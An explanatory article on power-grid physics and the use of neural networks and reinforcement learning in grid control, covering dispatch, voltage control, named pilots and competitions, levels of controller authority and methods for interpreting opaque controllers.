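# Neural-Network Control of Power Grids: Opacity, Manipulation and Cascading Failure

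## How a power grid is kept in balance

A power grid is the network of power plants, lines, transformers and switches that carries electricity from generators to the people who use it. For most of their history, grids have run on control rules that engineers wrote by hand. Grid companies and their suppliers now also use machine learning, particularly neural networks, which are mathematical functions fitted to data. Some of these networks forecast demand, some recommend actions to human operators, and a few adjust equipment directly. They are fast and can handle grids that have become hard to model, but they are hard to inspect. In bad conditions, a wrong action on a grid can set off a cascading failure, a sequence of outages in which each one helps cause the next. The harm a wrong action could do depends on the physics of the grid and on what other controls are available to correct it.

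### Frequency and inertia

Large grids run on alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction, completing 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in the United States. The wires store almost no energy, so generators must supply as much power as consumers draw, plus losses, at every moment. In this balance, a battery counts as a consumer while it charges and as a generator while it discharges.

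In a coal, gas, nuclear or hydroelectric plant, a turbine spins a heavy rotor. All the rotors on one grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency. If a plant fails, consumers keep drawing the same power, and the shortfall comes from the kinetic energy of the remaining rotors, which slow down. So frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Engineers call the stored energy inertia. The rotors' response needs no sensors or software. *Inertia in the NEM explained* (2023), a guide from the Australian market operator AEMO, describes it as instantaneous and inherent in the physics of the machine.

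A formula in ENTSO-E's *Rate of Change of Frequency (ROCOF) withstand capability* (2017), guidance from the association of European transmission operators, gives the speed of the fall just after a loss. With the machines lumped together it reads:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here df/dt is the rate of change of frequency in hertz per second, f0 is the normal frequency, and ΔP is the power suddenly lost. S is the combined rating of the rotating generators still connected. H is their inertia constant, the number of seconds a generator could deliver its rated power from its kinetic energy alone. The equation has a factor of 2 because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a rotor that gives up 1% of its energy slows by about 0.5%.

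If a 50 Hz grid loses 1.5 GW of generation and still has 30 GW of generators online, with an inertia constant H of 4 s, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.31 Hz per second. With H = 2 s, it falls twice as fast.

Even small drops in frequency matter because the margins are small. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) works through a similar case at 60 Hz, in which one of thirty 1,000 MW generators fails. Frequency drops at 0.26 Hz per second and would reach 59.5 Hz in about two seconds. In most of the United States, automatic switches begin to cut off customers at that level to save the rest of the grid. A loss of 2,000 MW shortens the time to about one second, and a loss of 500 MW lengthens it to more than six, partly because many industrial motors draw less power as frequency falls and that reduction offsets a larger share of a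 small shortfall.

Typical inertia constants range from 2 to 7 seconds, according to Denholm and colleagues, and an online generator contributes the same inertia at partial output as at full output. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries usually connect through inverters, electronic converters that provide no inertia by themselves. As these sources replace rotating generators, H × S shrinks and frequency changes faster. Inverters can also detect a drop in frequency and raise output many times faster than a steam valve can, so a grid with less inertia is not necessarily less secure, but it relies more on control software.

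Controllers never measure the formula's value exactly. According to ENTSO-E, instruments must filter the signal, which takes time, and will most likely report a slower change than the theoretical maximum. Gutiérrez-Florensa, Sanniti and colleagues say in *Theoretical and Experimental Limitations of RoCoF Estimation* (2025) that a precise estimate is crucial for secure operation because the rate reflects both the available inertia and the size of the imbalance.

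### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, differs from place to place. Operators have to keep voltage within a certain range at each location, because motors stall if it is too low, and insulation and electronics fail if it is too high.

Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power. Coils, such as those in motors and transformers, repeatedly take energy from the grid to build a magnetic field and return it within each cycle. Capacitors do the same with an electric field, taking in energy while coils return it. Neither uses up energy on average, but the current flowing back and forth takes up capacity on the lines and shifts the voltage. By convention, coils consume reactive power and capacitors produce it. A local shortage lowers the voltage and a surplus raises it. Reactive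 power travels poorly over long distances, so operators have to correct the voltage nearby, using a capacitor bank, a generator, a solar inverter, or a transformer with adjustable taps that change its voltage ratio.

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power almost completely. The blackout affected 55 million people and more than 30 GW, according to Bialek (2026), who traces the direct cause to overlooked interactions between voltage stability and oscillations (slow swings of power across the grid). The expert panel's final report (ENTSO-E, 2026) identified many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and generators that disconnected. The panel called the blackout the "first of its kind", and ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) explains this as the first blackout caused by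 overvoltage. Machine learning was not among the factors identified, but the blackout shows that voltage problems can make a grid collapse, and much of the research on learned control concerns voltage.

### Line limits and N-1 security

Current heats a power line and makes it sag. A line that sags far enough can touch a tree and short-circuit, so every line has a limit on the power it may carry. Power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so operators cannot simply steer it away from a line at its limit. When one line drops out, its share moves to the others at once.

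Operators run the grid with enough spare capacity to stay within its limits after the loss of any single line, generator or transformer. This rule is called N-1 security. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 1,000 MW, connect a region to the rest of the grid. Together they could carry 3,000 MW, but N-1 limits them to 2,000 MW because if one fails, the other two must carry the whole flow. After a failure, operators must adjust generation until the grid could survive another. Until they finish, a second loss may push the grid past its limits.

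### Layers of control

No single controller does all this. Several layers work at different speeds, and the fastest have the simplest rules.

| Layer | Typical speed | What it does | Where the decision sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Fractions of a second | Open a switch when current, voltage or frequency crosses a setting | A device on the spot |
| Primary frequency response | Seconds | Raises or lowers a plant's output as frequency drifts | The plant's own governor |
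| Automatic generation control | Minutes | Brings frequency, and power exchanges with neighbouring areas, back to plan | A central computer |
| Dispatch | Every few minutes | Sets how much each plant produces | Control-centre or market software, under operators |
| Day-ahead planning | Hours to a day | Chooses which plants to start and what reserves to hold | Market and planning staff, with software |

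A relay protects a particular piece of equipment or area and acts on what it measures there, which can harm the grid as a whole. Some small generators have relays that disconnect them when frequency changes quickly, on the assumption that a rapid change means the generator has been cut off from the main grid. According to ENTSO-E, the British setting was 0.125 Hz per second until shortly before 2017. At that setting, a fall of 0.31 Hz per second, as in the worked example, could have disconnected healthy generators during a shortage.

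Primary response depends on headroom, because a plant already at full output can contribute inertia but no extra power. Governors also react in proportion to the frequency deviation, so they stop the fall without fully restoring the frequency. The next layer of control restores it using an "area control error", which Chen, Qu and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems* as the weighted frequency deviation plus the deviation in power exchanged with neighbours. A central computer shifts the plants' targets until this error is close to zero. People influence dispatch and planning, but not the response in the first seconds of a disturbance.

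### The dispatch problem

Dispatch means deciding how much each power plant, battery or flexible load produces or consumes. Operators state it as an optimisation. Write p_i for the output of plant i, c_i(p_i) for its cost, D for total demand including losses, and F_l for the flow on line l. The problem is then:

minimise Σ c_i(p_i)

subject to

- Σ p_i = D (supply equals demand);
- p_i,min ≤ p_i ≤ p_i,max for every plant;
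- −F_l,max ≤ F_l ≤ F_l,max for every line.

Limits on how much power a line can carry can make electricity more expensive. For example, a city might need 900 MW, with a distant plant able to supply all of it at €30 per megawatt-hour and a plant in the city producing at €80. With no line limit, the distant plant supplies it all for €27,000 an hour. If the line between them can carry only 600 MW, the local plant has to produce the other 300 MW, and the hourly cost rises to €42,000. Because of this added cost, there is always some pressure to run lines close to their limits.

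N-1 security makes the problem much larger because flows must stay within limits both in the intact grid and after the loss of any single component. A grid with 2,000 lines and 2,000 possible single failures requires four million line checks. The exact alternating-current equations are also nonlinear, so operators often solve a simplified version and then check the answer. Day-ahead planning adds yes-or-no decisions about whether to run each plant, because a large thermal plant can take hours to start and cannot run at very low output.

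### What the control room knows

Operators monitor the grid through connected systems. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects readings from substations every few seconds and carries commands back to switches and plants. The energy management system is software that uses those readings to run automatic generation control, check what would happen if each component failed, and support dispatch.

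Before those programs use the raw readings, a calculation called state estimation turns the noisy, redundant measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. Meters drift, messages arrive late, and some places have no meter. If the meter at one end of a line reads 100 MW going in, the meter at the other end reads 92 MW coming out, and the line should lose only about 1 MW, at least one reading is wrong. The estimator looks for the set of voltages across the grid that best fits all the readings, with more weight on the more accurate meters. If one reading is still far from the value those voltages imply, the software flags it as bad and repeats the calculation without it.

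The check works because the readings overlap, so it can compare them with one another and with a model of the grid. It cannot compare them with the grid's actual state, so errors that agree with each other can pass. All downstream software, whether written by engineers or trained, starts from the estimator's output or from less processed readings.

### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

To hold voltages steady in a district with many solar panels, a conventional controller might use a single rule at each inverter, absorbing a fixed amount of reactive power for every percent that voltage rises above normal. An engineer picks the amount, and anybody can read the rule. A learned controller gets its rule for turning measurements into actions from training. If that rule is a neural network, it is a neural controller. The network takes in a list of numbers, here perhaps 100 voltages and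 power flows, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The last layer gives the settings for, say, ten inverters. With two middle layers of 256 units each, this modest network has about 94,000 adjustable numbers. Training starts from more or less random values and changes them a little at a time, in whichever direction improves the result.

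Training also needs a numerical measure of what counts as better. If engineers already have a good answer for each situation, training can reduce the gap between the network's output and that answer. Often they don't, and they can then use reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error. Chen and colleagues set out its parts. The state describes the grid at one moment, including its voltages, power flows and perhaps the positions of transformer taps. The action is what the controller changes, such as the reactive power of each inverter. The policy is the function from state to action, here the neural network. The reward is a score for each step. A simple reward for this controller would be minus the sum of (v_i − 1)² over all locations, where v_i is the voltage at location i as a fraction of normal, so the score is zero when every voltage is normal. At each step the policy chooses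 an action, a simulator works out the new voltages, and the reward is calculated from them. Over many thousands of steps, with some random variation so that the policy tries new actions, training adjusts the weights to favour actions that led to higher total reward. The total includes rewards from later steps, usually discounted, because an action that helps now can leave the grid in a worse position a few minutes later.

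Designing the reward takes judgement, and Chen and colleagues know of no general rule except that it should reflect the goal of control. The formula above does not penalize wear, so if the controller could also move transformer taps, which are mechanical and wear out, training would not discourage frequent moves until an engineer added a penalty for each one. The formula also doesn't treat a dangerous voltage at one location as a special case, so a single location 10% too high incurs the same penalty as a hundred locations each 1% too high. Grid companies generally do not let poorly trained policies act on real grids, so training usually relies on simulators or on records of what existing controllers did.

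## What learned controllers do on power grids, and how much authority they have

The damage a learned system can do depends on its authority, meaning which equipment its output can change and who can stop it. A neural network that forecasts tomorrow's demand can have almost the same internal structure as one that sets a generator's voltage. But a mistake by the forecasting network has to pass through other software, and usually past a person, before it changes anything on the grid.

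### A scale of authority

| Authority | What goes in | What comes out | How often | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that feeds a conventional optimiser | Weather, past demand, meter readings | Expected demand, wind and solar output, battery charge | Every few minutes to once a day | Operators can correct it, and the optimiser still enforces grid limits |
| Recommendation that a person approves | State of the grid, maintenance requests, operating procedures | A warning or a ranked list of actions | On request, or every few minutes | The operator, before anything happens |
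| Automatic action within fixed limits | Local voltages, prices, battery charge | Settings for devices, inside a range that engineers chose | Seconds to minutes | The device's own protection, its owner or the company running the software |
| Unrestricted closed loop | State of the grid | Commands to any equipment the policy covers | As fast as data arrives | Nobody beforehand; operators can only switch it off |

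The last two rows both describe closed-loop operation, in which a controller's output acts on equipment without a person approving each action. They differ in whether something outside the learned part of the controller limits the action. For example, an inverter that accepts reactive-power commands only up to 30% of its rating will reject a command for 80%, regardless of which neural network sent it.

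A forecast has the least direct authority, but a bad one can still do harm. If it puts tomorrow's peak 3,000 MW too low, even an optimiser that works correctly will start too few plants, and by the time the error shows it may be too late to start more.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), finds that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation. It cites some closed-loop successes, chiefly at the utility Entergy Louisiana, whose software uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing. The software has reportedly prevented 536 outages by rerouting power automatically. However, the example is only partly closed-loop, because it also involves people replacing transformers and sending out crews, and the figure does not separate that work from automatic switching.

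### Surrogate models for optimal power flow

Optimal power flow is the dispatch problem with the grid's flow equations and limits included. Conventional solvers solve it in repeated steps, which takes time on a large grid. A surrogate model is a neural network that imitates the solver. Engineers generate thousands of situations by varying demand, available plants and line outages. The solver finds the cheapest safe dispatch for each one, and the network trains on those answers. The trained network then computes a dispatch for a new situation in a single pass.

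The cheapest dispatch usually sits right on a limit, so a small error can exceed it. For the city in the earlier dispatch example, the correct answer is 600 MW from the distant plant, which is all the line can carry, and 300 MW from the local one. A surrogate with an error of half a percent might return 603 MW and 297 MW. That dispatch costs €41,850 an hour instead of €42,000, so it looks slightly better than the true optimum, but it overloads the line. Stewart and colleagues describe hybrids that deal with this by using a physics-based check, or a simpler optimisation, to verify the action a network proposes. Checking one dispatch takes much less work than finding the best one, so a hybrid can keep most of the network's speed.

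ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity load in Texas, lists faster optimal power flow calculations only as a possible use of AI. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the current calculation is so slow that staff have to limit the scope of their real-time studies.

Surrogates have got further with power flow, a simpler calculation that works out voltages and line flows once every plant's output is set. ThinkLabs AI (2026), a supplier, announced results with the utility Southern California Edison from a model trained on tens of thousands of power-flow scenarios. The company says it can process a year of hourly data for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes. It also says the software can write an engineering report with recommendations in under 90 seconds, for requests that now take 30 to 35 days. Engineers spend only about six hours of that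 time on each request. The rest of the delay comes from the volume of requests and their other duties, so faster calculation accounts for only part of the possible saving. The announced work is for planning new connections, where engineers have time to catch an error before any equipment changes.

### Reinforcement learning for voltage control

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a controller called Grid Mind. Its developers worked at GEIRI North America, a California research company, with funding from State Grid, the Chinese grid company. They used a standard test model with five generators and 14 buses, which are the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect.

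The state is a list of power flows and bus voltages. The action sets a voltage target for each generator, choosing from five values between 0.95 and 1.05 times normal. Five generators with five choices each give 3,125 combinations. Shi and Wang (2019), in *Grid Mind*, a slide presentation on the same system, used only the 120 combinations that give each generator a different value. They found that performance fell as the number of possible actions grew. With the shorter list, however, the controller could never hold all five generators at normal voltage.

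Training repeats a loop:

1. A simulator solves the power flow for a random operating condition.
2. If any voltage is outside the range from 0.95 to 1.05, the controller picks an action.
3. The simulator solves the power flow again and calculates a reward, which is negative for voltages outside the range and strongly negative if any goes below 0.8 or above 1.25.
4. The loop ends when every voltage is back in range, the calculation finds no solution, or the controller runs out of attempts.

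The final score is the average reward per attempt, so a single action that solves the problem beats a series of four.

Grid Mind's network does not output an action directly. It outputs an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, training corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

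Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 40, the reward is 20, the best estimate in the new state is 50, and γ is 0.9. The reward plus the discounted best estimate is 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65, so with α at 0.1 the estimate rises from 40 to 42.5.

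Diao and colleagues trained the controller on 10,000 random conditions, with each load between 80% and 120% of its base value. It needed two actions to correct the voltages in the eighth case, but only one to clear six violations in the 5,000th. They repeated the training with random line outages, then tested a trained controller on 10,000 new cases and reported outstanding performance. The test cases were generated by the same kind of random process as the training cases, and the simulator covered only steady conditions, leaving out the moments just after a fault. The results are good evidence that the method can learn the task, but little evidence of how it would perform on a real grid.

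In this design, operators verify each suggested action before anyone carries it out. Shi and Wang expected that to change, with Grid Mind serving as an operator's assistant in the medium term and becoming "the core of power system operation ROBOT" in the long term.

### The Jiangsu project

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a software prototype in a real control centre, at State Grid's company in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. The prototype exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. It used soft actor-critic, a method that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. The method adds a bonus for varied actions so that training does not settle too early on one strategy. The agents had to keep voltages in range and reduce transmission losses without overloading any line.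 They trained mainly offline, with periodic updates online.

The prototype had a live connection, but there is little evidence that it controlled anything. The paper's abstract bases its results on numerical studies using snapshots of the actual grid, which does not establish that the prototype sent commands to generators. The abstract does not mention any equipment that acted on the agents' output or any person who approved it, although the original Grid Mind design included an operator in that role. It is also unclear what happened to the prototype. Jiangsu is best described as a pilot on live data, not as a case of a neural network running a provincial grid.

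The agents produced an action in under 20 milliseconds, and new data arrived only every five minutes, so an operator would have had time to review each suggestion.

Two related studies used real data from Chinese grids but did not control the grids live. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), also from GEIRI North America, tested agents on planning cases from Zhejiang province. The agents first adjusted generators and then, if lines were still overloaded, moved load at local substations. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operational data from the East China Grid. Three of its agents solved every frequency problem, which was their main task, but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases.

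### Network switching and the RTE competitions

Operators can sometimes relieve an overloaded line by rearranging how equipment connects inside a substation, without changing any power plant's output. Many substations have two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and customers attach. Moving some of these attachments to the second busbar splits the substation electrically and changes the paths power takes through the grid. This costs little because the switches already exist, but a substation with k attachments has 2^(k−1) ways to divide them between two busbars. Fourteen substations with four attachments each have 8^14 joint arrangements, or more than four trillion.

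The French transmission operator RTE ran a series of competitions on this problem called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants submit programs, called agents, that each run a simulated grid. At every step the agent receives line loadings, generation, demand and switch positions, and can change connections or do nothing. The simulator then calculates the new power flows. Lines that stay overloaded disconnect, and the run ends early if the grid can no longer supply its customers.

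In 2021, a winning team published an actor-critic learning method that acts at irregular intervals and rates the grid layout that a switching action would produce. Hand-written rules were still competitive in 2023, when *Managing power grids through topology actions* compared learned agents with advanced rule-based ones.

*Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans, 2020) describes a simpler experiment. An agent trained on one carefully chosen scenario for a 14-bus grid successfully ran the grid for a week in 965 of 1,000 scenarios. That is impressive after training on a single scenario, but far less reliable than a grid needs. If the odds were the same each week and the weeks were independent, the agent would have about a 16% chance of getting through a year. Its developers, one of whom worked at the Dutch-German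 operator TenneT, had in mind a tool that suggests actions to people in the control room.

Larger and more realistic tasks remain hard. Researchers from universities, RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz built *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tests that runs on RTE's simulator. The tests include safety limits and control rules drawn from the operators' experience. The researchers report that existing methods struggle with the grid's complex dynamics, uncertainty, long horizons and hard physical limits.

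### Fleets run by suppliers' software

Electricity suppliers and software companies also control large numbers of small devices in homes and businesses. Stewart and colleagues list products from GE Vernova, Uplight and Kraken that dispatch these devices based on grid conditions, market prices and customers' needs.

Suppose an electric car plugs in at 6 p.m. and needs 20 kilowatt-hours by 7 a.m. A 7 kW charger can deliver that in just under three hours, so the software can choose when to charge during the thirteen hours available. A learned model can predict when the driver will leave and what power will cost in each hour. An optimiser or a learned policy then picks the cheapest hours, and the software sends the charger a start command. Instead of the departure time, the software uses stored energy for a home battery and room temperature for a heat pump.

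No person approves each command. The device rejects settings that would damage it, and customers can usually ask for an immediate charge or turn up the heating. This puts the fleets at the third level of the scale, automatic action within fixed limits. But these limits mostly protect the device and its owner, while the effect on the grid depends on the fleet's combined demand. If 100,000 cars start charging together at 7 kW each, they add 700 MW, about the output of a large power plant.

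Some of this control may move into the meters. Stewart and colleagues report that the meter company Itron is adding NVIDIA processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. Voltage optimisation is one potential application.

RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a simulation of one very cold week in Europe, which suggests that the benefits depend heavily on the application. In the simulation, software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and reduced average costs by around 10%. Shifting consumption to cheaper hours had little effect on prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand.

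### What operators use in 2025 and 2026

Forecasting is the clearest case of live use. ERCOT runs one tool that predicts how much energy batteries hold and another that predicts how much power large flexible loads will draw. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps, and both update every hour. Most of the models are combinations of decision trees, which sort data through a series of yes-or-no questions. A neural network adds forecasts for some extreme weather. Staff use the results to find and analyse problems in the market. Another project, to detect faulty inputs behind odd market prices, was still in development in August 2025.

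California's grid operator, CAISO, has concentrated on using AI for paperwork. Its staff must check every request to take a line or power plant out of service, because a wrong entry can mislead the studies that depend on it. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by CAISO's technology chief, Abdul-Rahman, and a senior adviser, Gopinathan, describes a pilot of Genie, an assistant that uses large language models. Genie takes in new requests, past records and operating procedures. It flags unusual entries, lists affected parts of the grid and suggests next steps, with references to the supporting documents, but operators make the final decision.

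Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that in July 2025 operators were testing four separate components of Genie, including one that extracts keywords and one that finds similar past outages. The supplier, OATI, hoped to add the pilot to CAISO's outage software by December, and the first measure of success was whether reviews took less time. This is more modest than OATI's statement to the press that Genie would make California the first state to actively manage power outages with AI. These functions don't give Genie control of equipment, though a wrong summary could still influence a decision.

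At PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, several projects never reached regular use. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model that forecast power exchanges with some neighbouring grids exceptionally well. PJM planned to put it into production but dropped it because nobody was assigned to maintain it. The company also tested a method for choosing which customers to disconnect in an emergency. Its existing tools suited one failure and one overloaded element at a time, but a storm in 2022 had caused 16 simultaneous transmission outages. The new method passed its tests, but staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan.

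European operators appear in this record mostly as research partners, through RTE's competitions, TenneT's experiment and *RL2Grid*. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) cites GridOptions, a switching tool for real-world congestion management that works a day ahead, when staff have time to examine a proposal. In China, Xinhua reported a trial of almost two months in the city of Nantong that used AI algorithms to balance the load across the three phases of low-voltage circuits. Automatic devices made the adjustments, but on a local circuit and not the transmission grid.

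Many of the newest projects have only been announced. On 22 July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 research projects under its Genesis Mission, several of them about grid operation. Nearly all are Phase I awards to test whether an approach deserves more investment, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). Siemens Energy leads one of the projects, on network switching, with a national laboratory, a university and the municipal utility in Orlando, Florida. The project's title includes "autonomous topology control at scale", but the plan is to build an open-source prototype that ranks switching options by risk, with operators reviewing each one. The Southwest Power Pool, a US grid operator, is working with Hitachi and NVIDIA to shorten its 18-to-27-month studies of new power plants by up to 80%. Stewart and colleagues reported that pilots would begin in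 the winter of 2025–26, with the conventional studies still available for comparison.

### The case for adoption

Supporters of learned control argue first that it can respond faster than human operators. Shi and Wang point out that modern sensors update every fraction of a second, while operators take seconds to minutes to decide, so most of the readings are useful only for analysis after an event. A trained policy could act on them during the disturbance.

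Their second argument is that wind and solar power are variable. Operators often work from tables of actions that engineers prepared for the worst conditions they expected. Diao and colleagues argue that future conditions are now so hard to predict that these tables are either too cautious, which wastes money, or too risky. ERCOT similarly argues that forecasting methods that rely on past data and linear models miss the complex patterns of a modern grid.

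Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the Genesis Mission summit that uncertainty about demand, generation and weather can produce billions of plausible scenarios. "Today, we only analyze a few, which is crazy," he said. His laboratory's GridSearch system uses a surrogate model to screen thousands of places where a data centre could connect. According to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, Hamann claims speed-ups of up to a thousandfold, with studies that once took months finishing in minutes.

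Two US power companies also claim financial savings. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings of $20 million from optimising dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. Any such figure depends on an estimate of what dispatch would have cost without the software, in the same weather and at the same fuel prices, because nobody can observe that cost directly.

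These arguments justify giving learned controllers different amounts of authority. Studying more scenarios requires only a fast surrogate model and an engineer who checks the important results, and better forecasts can go into the optimisers that operators already trust. Only the speed argument supports closed-loop control, because waiting for a person's approval would use up most of the time saved. The speed argument is strongest for disturbances that develop within seconds, but the best-documented uses at ERCOT, CAISO and PJM are for slower work.

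## Why a neural controller is hard to inspect

An auditor examining a grid controller wants to know why it chose an action and what it would do in other conditions. Conventional dispatch software provides much of this information along with its answer, whereas a neural controller provides only the answer. The methods for explaining that answer afterwards can be misleading.

### What an auditor can read in a dispatch program

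Engineers state a dispatch program's objective and limits in writing before it runs. Suppose a town needs 150 MW. A distant plant can produce up to 400 MW at €20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it carries at most 100 MW. Power from a local plant costs €50 per megawatt-hour. The program runs the distant plant at 100 MW and the local one at 50 MW, which costs 100 × 20 + 50 × 50 = €4,500 an hour.

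The solver also calculates a shadow price for each limit, which is how much the total cost would fall if that limit were one unit looser. If the line could carry 101 MW, the local plant would need to produce only 49 MW, and the cost would drop to €4,470. The line's shadow price is therefore €30 an hour for each extra megawatt. The distant plant's own limit has a shadow price of zero, because raising it to 401 MW would save nothing with the same line.

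The auditor can see from these numbers that the expensive plant is running because the line is full, and that the line's shadow price equals the difference between the two plants' costs. The numbers also help the auditor find mistakes. If the program had run the plants at 90 and 60 MW, the auditor could see that the line had room for another 10 MW of cheap power, so either the solver had failed or somebody had entered the wrong limit.

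### What an auditor can read in a neural network

Now suppose a surrogate model does the same job. For a demand of 150 MW, it also returns 100 and 50 MW. The auditor can read its weights and try other inputs. For 80 MW it returns 80 and 0, and for 120 MW it returns 100 and 20. All three answers fit the rule "use the distant plant until the line is full", but the auditor has guessed that rule from three cases.

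An engineer could build this rule by hand as a network with one unit, which computes the local plant's output as max(0, D − 100), where D is demand. The distant plant supplies the rest. The line limit is easy to find because it is the number 100. Training rarely produces such a simple network. It adjusts all the weights together to reduce the total error, so the bend at 100 MW usually comes from the combined output of many units, and no single weight equals the limit. The voltage controller in the earlier example has about 94,000 unlabeled weights.

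Such a network can be rewritten exactly as a series of yes-or-no questions. For any input, each unit either passes on its total or outputs zero, and once that pattern is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. In *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, Logemann and Veith use an algorithm that turns each unit's on-or-off test into a question in a decision tree. Each branch ends in the formula for one region of inputs, and the algorithm removes branches that no input can reach. The tree is exact, but it can grow very large. A network with 512 units has 2^512 conceivable patterns, a number with 155 digits, although most never occur. To make the regions easier to read, Logemann and Veith fit a box inside each one, defined by a simple range for each input. In their two-dimensional illustration, the largest box covers only 59% of the region.

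### Three kinds of opacity

A controller can be opaque because nobody can read its control rule from the weights, because its supplier withholds the model or the data, or because it keeps changing. These problems need different remedies.

When a neural controller's rule is unreadable, even its developers cannot read it. A supplier can also keep the rule secret for commercial reasons, as it can with any software, even a one-line formula. Stewart and colleagues describe utilities that build their own models, buy tools with built-in AI, or install devices that contain it. Large utilities can often test a product on their own equipment. Small ones often lack the bargaining power to get a supplier to change it. A contract could give an auditor access, but suppliers may resist because a competitor could copy a fully disclosed model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) seeks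 a compromise in which the supplier truthfully explains individual decisions but keeps the rest of the model secret. An auditor would then know the reasons for past decisions without knowing the whole rule.

Retraining makes a neural controller harder to inspect, even for people with full access. The Jiangsu prototype's agents, for example, received periodic updates from new data. A new version can have the same average score as the old one and still act differently in a particular state, so an audit covers only the version examined. When engineers update conventional software, they can list the lines they changed. Retraining may change nearly every weight slightly, and comparing the old and new weights does not show which actions differ. The practical remedy is to store every version and test each new one on a fixed set of cases before it goes into service.

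### Attributing an action to its inputs

Most work on unreadable rules tries to measure how much each input contributed to an output. A common measure is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, apply it to a neural surrogate for optimal power flow. For input i, the value is:

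φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The formula gives the average change in the expected output when input i is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time.

Hamilton, Stiasny and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems*, trained a model made of decision trees to predict the flow on one line of a 9-bus test grid from the output of two generators. With no information about the generators, the model's expected flow was −102.3 MW, where the sign gives the direction. In one case, generator 3's output of 267.8 MW moved the prediction by −10.2 MW, and generator 2's output of only 15 MW moved it by +82.6 MW, giving the model's actual prediction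 of −29.9 MW.

These figures agree with the physics of the grid. Each extra megawatt from generator 2 changes the flow by −0.3613 MW, and the generator was 235 MW below the middle of its range, which changes the flow by about +85 MW. Hamilton and colleagues used the Shapley values to recover sensitivities that matched the physical ones to within 0.0001 on all nine lines. However, their proof covers only linear models with independent inputs. They drew the two generators' outputs independently, but voltages and flows on a real grid are correlated.

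*XRL-LLM* (2026) applies the method to a neural voltage controller on a simulated 33-bus network. The controller has 37 inputs, so an exact calculation would involve 2^37 sets, or about 137 billion. The software estimates the values from 80 samples per decision, keeps the three largest, and passes them to a language model that writes an explanation for operators. To check the rankings, the researchers changed the loads, solved the power flow again, and looked at whether a change in the top-ranked input altered the controller's action. The score for causal faithfulness was 0.81 under critical loading, so the action did not always depend on the top-ranked input.

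Even a correct attribution shows only how much each input influenced the output. Chowdhury and colleagues object to the common assumption that the most influential inputs are the most vulnerable to attack, because a false value in an influential input may also be the easiest to detect.

### Imitating the network with a decision tree

Another approach is to train a simpler model to copy the network's choices. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, did this for a neural controller that switches equipment between busbars on a simulated 14-bus grid. They recorded the network's choices when at least one line was above 85% of its limit, then used them to train a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree's first split depends on which busbar a certain piece of equipment is connected to, and an engineer can trace any decision from that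 split to a leaf.

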